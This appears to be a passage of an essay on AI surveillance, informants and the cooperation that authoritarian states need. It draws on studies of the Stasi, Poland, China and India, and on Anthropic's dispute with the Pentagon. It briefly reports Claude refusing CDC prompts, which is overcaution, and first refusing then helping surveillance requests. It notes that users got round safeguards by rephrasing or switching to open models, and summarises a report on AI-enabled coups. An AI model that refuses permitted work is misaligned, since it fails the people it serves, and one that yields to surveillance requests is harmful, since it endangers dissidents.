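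Hager and Krakowski's explanation for the fall in sabotage is less convincing. They argue that protesters behaved well to avoid giving the government an excuse for violence, and that Solidarity made sure its members turned up for Saturday work. But their figures on Saturday work are from 1975 to 1979, before Solidarity was founded in 1980. Fear of getting caught seems a simpler explanation, although sabotage was also lower in places where officers had no instructions to look for it.

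### Secret police in 111 countries

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) studied 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010 and found that those with a secret police force had less protest. An agency counted as a secret police force if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the leader, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence, and used violent methods such as torture and arbitrary arrest.

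The researchers combined eight collections of protest data into a single score for each country and year, and measured how it changed when a country founded or abolished a secret police force, allowing for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War. Having a secret police force lowered the score by 0.27, a larger drop than South Africa's after its first multiparty elections in 1994. The estimate was similar in most of their checks, but less precise when they compared only years under the same regime.

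Choulis and colleagues suggest that secret police prevent protest by finding and breaking up opposition groups and by frightening everybody else. Their data can't show how much informants contribute. By their definition, a secret police force also tortures people or makes them disappear, which could deter protest even if the police knew very little.

This result and the Polish one could both be true. Poland had a secret police force throughout the period, so the Polish study compares towns with more and fewer officers, not a country with and without secret police. A secret police force might reduce protest across a whole country even if the most heavily policed towns strike more than the others.

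Poland was also unusual because in 1981 about a quarter of its people belonged to Solidarity, which could turn their anger into strikes. Most dictatorships have no such organisation for angry people to join. And the Polish secret police were easy to spot. Hager and Krakowski think surveillance provokes protest only if it is fairly visible, covers much of people's lives, and goes on for years. I doubt hidden surveillance of a few activists would have the same effect.

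### Fewer prisoners, more harassment

In East Germany, the Stasi increasingly worked out of sight. Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, examined East German counties between 1984 and 1988. Counties with more informants per head had fewer political prisoners the following year and more cases of Zersetzung, the Stasi's hidden harassment of its opponents.

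Steinert gives two reasons why imprisonment fell. The Stasi preferred locking up a harmless person to missing an opponent, so better information spared some people it would otherwise have imprisoned by mistake. Informants also gave the Stasi an alternative to imprisoning real opponents, known as Zersetzung, in which they spread rumours and set friends against each other. The evidence is stronger for the fall in imprisonment than for the rise in Zersetzung, which disappears in some versions of the analysis.

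People in heavily watched counties may also have dissented less, leaving the Stasi with fewer people to arrest. Steinert doubts this, because East Germans seldom knew how many informants were around them. But D'Acunto and colleagues found that people from counties with more informants remembered more surveillance, so they may have had some idea of how closely they were watched.

Choulis and colleagues cite another study in which political imprisonment in East Germany led to more protest. If both findings are right, informants may have prevented some protests by helping the Stasi avoid arrests that would have angered people. But hidden harassment doesn't deter people who never hear about it.

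### Why the Stasi could not stop the protests of 1989

In June 1989 the Stasi estimated that the organised opposition consisted of about 2,500 people in some 160 groups. It had informants in many of these groups, and some of these informants went on to lead new political parties that autumn. Yet infiltrating dissident groups was not enough to protect the East German state from dissent.

On 25 September several thousand people marched through Leipzig after the Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church. On 9 October about 70,000 marched, and by the end of the month the crowds had grown to several hundred thousand. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. A few months later, 76 per cent of East Germans polled said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

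The economist Timur Kuran explained this surprise in *Now Out of Never* (1991) with what he calls preference falsification, hiding one's real political views in public for fear of the consequences. If most people do this, opponents of the government don't know how many others agree with them, and each may stay at home because everybody else seems content.

Kuran assumes that each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting before that person joins. In his example, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because one person is only 10 per cent of the group and everyone else's threshold is at least 20.

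Suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20 per cent has a bad day at work and becomes willing to join at 10 per cent. That person joins the first protester, which brings the total to 20 per cent. This is enough for the next person to join, whose arrival is enough for the one after that, and so on until nine out of ten people are protesting instead of one.

An informant would have struggled to predict this. Beforehand, the two societies differ only in one person's threshold, and people may not know their own thresholds until they see a crowd outside. The Stasi knew that many East Germans were unhappy, but it could not know how many would go out into the street if 5,000 others did.

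The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), emphasised what people learned from the Leipzig marches. In her account, people at home saw from a large turnout how widespread discontent was. She argued that people learn much more from a crowd that looks like their neighbours than from activists who would protest anyway, and that a march that draws fewer people than expected can weaken a movement.

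Events outside the country also changed what people were willing to do. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms made it less likely that Soviet tanks would intervene, as they had in 1953. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, and thousands of East Germans left through it.

Once the crowds had formed, informants were of little use. If one person in 90 was an informant, a crowd of 70,000 would have included nearly 800 of them, but they could report only what anyone could see. New Forum, the largest of the new opposition groups, published its founding appeal with the names and addresses of its first signatories, much as the students in Katowice had put their names on notice boards. Stopping the crowds would have required force on a huge scale, and on 9 October the state held back.

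### What AI could change about a cascade

Kuran's argument depends on neither citizens nor the government knowing what people really think. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, distinguishes citizens' lack of information about each other from rulers' lack of information about individual citizens. Digital surveillance can solve the second problem without solving the first. A government that reads private messages might know that 60 per cent of a town opposes it while each of those people still feels alone in their opposition.

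Such a government could look for the people with the lowest thresholds. In Kuran's example, arresting the one person who protests alone prevents the revolution, even after the other person's bad day. But if people know that software reads their messages, they will hide their views there too, and the government will be nearly as ignorant as before. Thresholds are also as hard for software to find as for an informant, since nobody writes down how large a crowd they would join.

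### Political arrests in China

Xu tested part of this argument on a Chinese police programme called the Golden Shield, which linked population records, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Between 2008 and 2012 the programme added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and city districts. Before that, the number of political prisoners had followed almost the same trend in the pilot areas as in other counties and districts.

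After the cameras came, the pilot counties each had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Across all the pilot counties, that is roughly 60 more prisoners a year. An estimate that uses a different statistical method and excludes Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang is less than half as large.

Xu also found that counties with an early version of the system increased spending on security faster and spending on welfare more slowly. Xu argues that a government has to keep everybody fairly content when it can't identify its opponents, but once it can, arresting them is cheaper. If Xu is right, surveillance would also harm people who never thought of protesting, because they would get less from the state.

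By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that dissidents had learned to hide. The other counties may also have caught up by installing cameras of their own.

This is the opposite of what Steinert found in East Germany, where more surveillance went with fewer political prisoners. Steinert's theory allows for both. A government that would rather jail too many people than too few jails fewer as its information improves, while a government that jails only confirmed opponents finds more of them to jail. A Stasi informant could also identify a dissident and quietly ruin that person's friendships, whereas a street camera can only help identify the dissident. Police still have to make an arrest or act in some other way.

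### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring whether there was less protest, which arrests don't show. It combines news reports of unrest in China since the early 2010s with records of what local police bought.

Police bought more face recognition software in the three months after unrest in their area. This makes it hard to tell whether the software works, because the places with the most software are also the places with the most unrest. Economists got round this by using the weather, which neither the police nor the protesters control. Some weather conditions make people more likely to gather in the street. If face recognition prevents unrest, those conditions should lead to less unrest in places that already have a lot of the software than in places that have little.

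A one standard deviation increase in the police's stock of face recognition software reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software made no noticeable difference, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought, which suggests that the result isn't just due to some places being richer or better run.

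Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so the police forces that bought the software may also have become stricter in other ways. The method is also best at detecting an effect on protests that might or might not happen. Someone who stays at home because of a thunderstorm probably wasn't very determined, so the study provides much less evidence about whether face recognition could have stopped the crowds in Leipzig.

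Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people one year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. So AI replaced some police work, but the study contains no figures on informants.

The effect may fade. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that digital surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday matters, partly because they watch themselves and each other, but that this weakens as they get used to being watched and learn what they can get away with. Staying away from a protest differs from obeying everyday rules because misjudging the risk can have much worse consequences.

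### Delhi, July and October 2026

Face recognition also works on people who belong to no group. According to Zalnieriute (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated a man's rights to private life and free expression by using face recognition to convict him over a demonstration he held alone. An informant would have been useless against him because he had no fellow organisers to inform on him.

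A protest in India suggests that police can use the technology to identify people in large crowds. In July 2026 students protested at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in New Delhi, after exam papers leaked. It was the largest youth protest in decades, according to Dawn's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* (2026), and police parked a van beside it with cameras on a tall mast. A screen inside the van appeared to show protesters' names next to matching photographs and the probability of each match, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (2026).

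The police told India's Supreme Court that they had used the facial recognition system only to find people with criminal records, and that it had identified 2,873 of them in a week, as Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. Officers also wrote down the Instagram names of people arriving, according to a Reuters story on Nukta. The system also made mistakes, apparently identifying people as present at a protest when they were in jail, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026).

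*Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026) describes how police acted before a demonstration in New Delhi on 10 October, part of a wave of protests in defence of the right to vote. They detained more than 5,000 people, closed train stations, sent targeted warnings, and stopped the main organisers at their homes, at transport hubs and at airports. *The global net* (Anna, 2026), a newsletter on surveillance, summarises Sinha's article as showing that police used face recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to protests.

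It is hard to say how much of this depended on AI. Police don't need face recognition to find a well-known organiser at home, or to stop everybody by closing a station. The software is most useful for picking out less prominent people in a crowd of travellers, but nobody has published how many of the 5,000 the police found that way.

Lohmann's account helps explain why police benefit from stopping people on their way to a protest rather than arresting them a week later, after the crowd has formed. If 5,000 people never arrive, those watching at home see a smaller crowd and may conclude that few others share their views.

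### Safety in numbers

In the past, a large crowd protected the people in it from arrest. If the police can arrest 500 people in a day, each protester in a crowd of 1,000 has a 50 per cent chance of arrest, compared with 0.7 per cent in a crowd of 70,000. Each person who joins makes the protest safer for the others, which is one reason people in Kuran's model have thresholds.

Face recognition lets the police identify protesters and arrest them later. At 500 arrests a day, they would need 140 days to arrest all 70,000, and most protesters could still hope to avoid arrest. An automatic penalty, such as a fine or a travel ban, could reach all of them on the same day. A larger crowd would then offer no protection from that penalty, and a cascade would be much harder to start.

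The penalty would also give 70,000 people and their families a new reason to be angry, as political imprisonment seems to have done in East Germany. The government would have to decide whether to punish so many, and officials would have to cooperate.

In 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify and fine people who took part. On 28 June well over 100,000 people marched anyway, far more than in earlier years. The police later announced that they would not punish the marchers. The threat of identification didn't prevent a large march, but Hungary was not a police state, and a fine is much less frightening than prison.

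### Protests that won

Indian farmers protested against three new farm laws for about a year in 2020 and 2021, while police filmed them with drones and used face recognition. After violence in Delhi in January 2021, police used the technology to search for participants, according to The Irish Times' *Indian police use facial recognition in search for farmer protesters*. The police chief said that nearly 400 officers had been injured and that police had detained nearly 70 people. *Exploring the use of tech-based tools in India to curb dissent* (Global Voices, 2022) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in November 2021 that the government would repeal all three laws.

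The farmers had little to hide, since they camped in the open and their demands were well known. A large share of India's workforce depends on agriculture, so a government that has to win elections could hardly ignore them. The police could use surveillance to identify who was there, but the government still needed farmers' votes.

Global Voices also mentions a protester in Kashmir who said people covered their faces when drones first appeared, but stopped once they got used to them. This fits Chen and Zhan's argument that the effect of surveillance wears off, though it's only one person's account.

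China's protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022 suggest that digital surveillance does not make protest impossible. The police could track phones, and they visited people who had taken part, but the government still dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably not the only reason, because the virus was already spreading fast and the lockdowns were very expensive. The protests also did not bring a change of government, and some protesters were punished afterwards.

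These cases show that successful protest is still possible under AI surveillance, but not how often surveillance prevents it, because nobody hears about demonstrations that organisers gave up planning. In every case, people were angry about something that plainly affected many others, such as a lockdown or a farm law. So, unlike many East Germans in 1989, they didn't need to discover that their neighbours agreed with them.

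### Private experiments

Many social changes begin with something most people disapprove of. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay from Schneier on Security, argues that AI surveillance could prevent such changes long before anyone organises a protest.

The essay's examples are same-sex relationships and the recreational use of marijuana. Both were once illegal and widely considered immoral. More people came to see them as acceptable while they were still illegal, and eventually the law changed in many places. For this to happen, some people had to break the law so that others could see that the results weren't terrible. If software detects, records and immediately punishes every offence, far fewer people will break the law.

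An essay on Schneier on Security predicts that AI will have this effect because it can watch private as well as public life without human analysts. The essay draws on Jon Penney's book about chilling effects. Penney argues that these effects grow when surveillance is combined with uncertainty, personalised messages and state authority.

This would also make preference falsification worse. People find out what others really think partly by taking small risks with friends, such as telling a joke about the president or bringing a boyfriend to dinner. If they stop taking these risks, they may never learn that their friends agree with them.

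The essay argues its claim but doesn't measure it, and there is some historical reason to doubt it. East Germany had one of the densest informant networks in the world, yet it stopped punishing sex between men in 1968. In the 1980s, gay and lesbian groups met under the protection of the church, even though the Stasi spied on them. Surveillance did not stop the groups from meeting, partly because the state no longer wanted to punish everything it found out.

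The argument is therefore strongest where a government enforces its laws automatically. For two men living as a couple in the 1950s to be punished, a neighbour had to notice, disapprove and write to the police, and an officer had to decide to follow up the letter. Many couples escaped punishment because the neighbour or the officer did nothing. Software that compares two phones' locations every night could report all such couples, including those whose neighbours would not have reported them.

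## What would a state with pervasive AI surveillance still need from its citizens?

When a neighbour sees a couple breaking the law and says nothing, the law goes unenforced. Informant systems depend on thousands of such choices, because they need many people to cooperate and each can withhold help. Some people refused to inform for the Stasi. Others agreed but then missed meetings, said only nice things about their friends, or confessed to the people they were supposed to watch. In China, most informants run by local bodies seem to provide no information.

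### Cooperation as a limit on rulers

*AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize power, argues that even dictators rely on others today. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If AI could do those jobs, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate. The report lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and argues that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

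The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and a secret police force could read text messages with far less capable AI. But the same reasoning applies to informants on a smaller scale, since a state that replaces an informant with software has one fewer person who could refuse.

Refusals limited rulers in the past, but their effect is easy to exaggerate. The Stasi found hundreds of thousands of informants, and an officer who failed with one candidate could try another. But informants are poor substitutes for each other, because each knows different people. If the only member of a church group who was willing to inform moved away, the Stasi couldn't learn the group's plans from informants at the local steelworks.

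People who take part in surveillance can also warn its target. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about an operation has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. The chance of a leak is then 87 per cent if 200 people know about the operation and 5 per cent if five do. A state that replaces most of the staff with software can therefore hide an operation much more easily, even if each remaining person is just as likely to talk.

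AI weakens these limits only where it can replace informants. A ruler who wants to know what a church group says when its members leave their phones at home still needs one of them to cooperate.

### What citizens volunteer and what the state takes

Rulers need to know what people want as well as who opposes them. Dimitrov describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which rulers get distorted information about discontent among the public and the elite, so they can't judge how much to repress and how much to concede. He distinguishes information that citizens volunteer, such as complaints, from information that the state collects without their consent. Informants' reports are mostly the second kind because the people they describe never agreed to be reported on, even though the informant may have been eager to help.

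Suppose the roof of a block of flats leaks and the housing manager has pocketed the repair money. A tenant who complains gives the address, names the manager and asks for a new roof, so the ruler learns how to make the tenants less angry. Software that reads the tenants' messages may find only that people in the building are angry and that some have started joking about the government, which mostly helps the ruler decide whom to watch.

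A ruler who relies on surveillance may stop getting complaints. People complain if they think it will help and won't get them into trouble, and surveillance can change both. Anyone who knows how closely the Chinese authorities watch petitioners has a reason not to petition. A government that thinks it already knows who its opponents are may also do less to fix the problems people complain about. Xu's finding that Chinese counties with an early digital surveillance system increased welfare spending more slowly fits this, though the finding doesn't directly concern complaints.

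Local officials could make the problem worse. The housing manager's friends in the town hall don't want the complaint to reach the capital, and surveillance software would help them find out who is about to send it. Dimitrov discusses collecting information through several channels at once as a remedy for officials who distort it. That works less well if the same officials control the software and can scare people away from the other channels.

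No study has yet measured whether AI surveillance reduces complaints, and it may not. People post complaints about rents and hospitals online without addressing them to anyone, and a language model can summarise millions of them. A government could also use AI to answer letters faster, which would encourage people to write. The outcome probably depends more on how the state treats people who complain than on the software. If the state punishes them, it can still collect their private messages, but people who know this will be careful there too, and the ruler may mistake their silence for contentment.

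### Enforcement

A government can freeze a bank account or send a fine from an office, and AI could let it do so automatically. To put someone in prison, it still needs officers to make the arrest, a prosecutor, a judge and guards. Milder control, such as visiting people on a watch list, also takes staff. The Chinese authorities' watch lists hold about ten million names, so one visitor for every ten names would mean roughly a million visitors.

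AI can reduce the force a state needs by helping police choose whom to use it on. A few officers can stop five organisers at their front doors, whereas stopping the crowds in Leipzig in 1989 would have taken thousands of men prepared to shoot at fellow citizens. If AI lets police catch organisers early, a state might need fewer enforcers in ordinary years, but it would still need just as many loyal ones if a crowd formed anyway.

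Enforcers can also do a job badly on purpose, for example by knocking once and reporting that nobody was home. Software makes this harder, like the app that scored officials in Xinjiang and the wristbands that track grid attendants in Shanghai. The state still needed people, but it could check whether they followed orders. Such monitoring may weaken the old limit on rulers more than replacing people does, because it leaves the officials in place and takes away their easiest way to refuse.

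A state also needs people to work and pay taxes. Solidarity's strikes hurt the Polish government because it needed what the strikers produced. Face recognition could have identified every miner who stayed at home, but the government would still have needed them to dig coal. AI that could also do the miners' work would be a much greater change than AI surveillance.

### Loyalty at the top

The people best placed to overthrow a dictator are often his own generals and security chiefs. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that this gives autocrats a "coercive dilemma", because security forces designed to manage the public differ from those designed to prevent a coup.

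Greitens argues that a ruler who fears a coup does best to split his security forces into rival agencies and fill them with people from groups he trusts, so that no agency is strong enough to remove him. But such agencies keep information from each other and have few contacts in the rest of society. A ruler who fears an uprising does better with one agency that recruits widely, because it will know more about the public, though it will also be more dangerous to him. Greitens draws on cases from Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, and on interviews with more than 140 people. She sees violence against civilians as a by-product of the ruler's choice, because agencies that know little about the public hurt more people, and officers competing with a rival agency may have reason to be brutal. Dimitrov describes a similar pattern in Argentina under the junta of 1976 to 1983, where uncoordinated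 intelligence work went together with excessive and poorly targeted repression.

AI might ease the dilemma by giving a divided, unpopular security force the information it used to lack. Officers who can read a neighbourhood's messages depend less on having grown up there or on finding informants who did. But surveillance data is most useful when combined, and a ruler afraid of a coup doesn't want a single agency to hold everyone's data, including his own. If he divides the data among rival agencies to protect himself, each one again knows less about the public.

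The ruler could also use the software on his own officials. Suppose that 1,000 senior officials include five plotters, and that the software correctly classifies 99 per cent of the plotters and 99 per cent of the others (invented numbers again). It would flag about five plotters and ten loyal officials. A list of 15 is short enough to check by hand, so the method suits a small elite much better than a whole population. But a nervous ruler might arrest all 15, and the remaining loyal officials would learn that loyalty doesn't protect them.

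Somebody also has to run this software, and could leave themselves off the list or add a rival to it. The ruler would then have to trust a few technicians as much as he once had to trust his security chief. No published study tests whether AI monitoring of officials prevents coups.

*Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025), a study of secret police, gives some idea of what else limits rulers. It examined 120 autocracies between 1951 and 2018 and found only 31 cases in which a ruler set up a secret police force. It then used statistical methods to narrow a long list of possible predictors to those that help predict when this happens. The remaining predictors included protests and movements opposed to the political system, and successful coups in neighbouring countries, but not coup attempts against the ruler himself. This suggests that rulers create these forces mainly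 against threats from outside the regime.

Mehrl and colleagues also conclude that a ruler needs enough money and enough personal power to create a secret police force. These findings are correlations. AI could plausibly reduce the money needed, since a single consultant built a national surveillance platform in Mali. Cheap software helps less with personal power, because colleagues who can stop a ruler from creating a secret police force can presumably also stop him from buying surveillance software.

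Mehrl and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that autocrats have reasons to keep their subordinates incompetent. A brilliant security chief is better at both catching plotters and plotting himself. With good software, a ruler could appoint a loyal but mediocre chief and still get competent analysis, but he would then depend on whoever supplied the software.

### Engineers and AI companies

If states need fewer informants and analysts, they may come to depend on engineers and the companies that make AI models. Some engineers have tried to use the influence this gives them. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers compete with Anthropic and might want the Pentagon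 as a customer.

But a state needs far fewer engineers to build a surveillance platform than the Stasi needed informants. The consultant in Mali needed no colleagues, only an AI model that would help. Anthropic reports that Claude refused some surveillance requests and carried out others, and that it at first refused the Chinese police academy student but then helped. The officers whom Martin Schubert turned away did not come back, but a user whom Claude refuses can rephrase the request a minute later.

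The user can also switch to other models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models, which people can run on their own computers, when the company's safeguards hindered them. Mali's platform now runs on local models too, which Anthropic can't control. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so a state that loses access to the best models may still have what it needs for surveillance.

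### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest test of whether an AI company can limit a government has come in the United States, where defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, so they gave people in other countries little protection.

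The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lays out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that AI allows kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the current laws.

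On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. That deal reportedly included a safety layer, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

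Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon (2–1) |
| Main reasoning | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | Weighing the risks of new technology is the secretary's responsibility |
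| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts. On 13 October the company asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had become public by early December.

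Hegseth argues for the government that the president and the officials he appoints, rather than "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces use their tools within the law. Many people who dislike mass surveillance could agree. If a company can forbid the government to do something that Congress allows, it has a power that no voter gave it, and another company might use that power for worse ends. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

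The other part concerns reliability. The Pentagon said Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The company provided evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court still took seriously a related danger, that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. This concern has some basis, because a model's training can make it refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which wasn't using the government version. Anthropic and its partners then worked to resolve the problem.

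Two of the three appeals judges had doubted at the May hearing that they could second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also warns that other American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

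Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon could still buy AI for surveillance from other suppliers. Anthropic concedes in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company is challenging the punishment for its refusal, and the courts have not decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

The restriction was also weaker than it appeared in the dispute, because it existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but the company has no access to the scores. If officials had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone inside the government had been willing to object and tell somebody.

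### A few companies or many reluctant citizens

A state that depends on a few companies for software needs only one of them to agree. Suppose five companies could supply it and each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is about 3 per cent. In practice the choices aren't independent, because a company that has watched the government punish a competitor is more likely to give in. Hegseth could put pressure on Anthropic in one meeting with a deadline. The Stasi had to persuade its informants one by one, and if it lost one, it could lose access to a group that nobody else could report on.

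Reluctant citizens look like the better check in this comparison, but it assumes that citizens are reluctant. Many were not, such as the people who willingly denounced others to the Gestapo. Reluctant people also don't necessarily hold back in the cases that matter most. An informant may protect his friends but report truthfully on a member of a minority he dislikes.

Companies are easier to hold to the law than informants. A parliament can ban a handful of firms from supplying software for mass surveillance, require them to keep records, and send inspectors to read the contracts, but it can't inspect the motives of 100,000 informants. Disputes with companies can also become public. Judge Lin's 59-page order includes private emails between Amodei and the Pentagon, whereas people who turned down the Stasi usually did so in front of one or two officers, and hardly anyone else heard about it.

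This advantage depends on a law worth enforcing and judges who can rule against the government. In a state without them, having few companies helps the ruler, who can compel each one to cooperate. The number of reluctant citizens matters more there, because a ruler who controls the courts still can't make an informant remember what a friend said.

Courts and AI companies may have little power to limit surveillance. In Mali, officers need no court order, and the company whose model helped build the surveillance platform can't switch it off. The people who could still limit its use are the phone network staff who supply the data and the officers who choose which numbers to look up.
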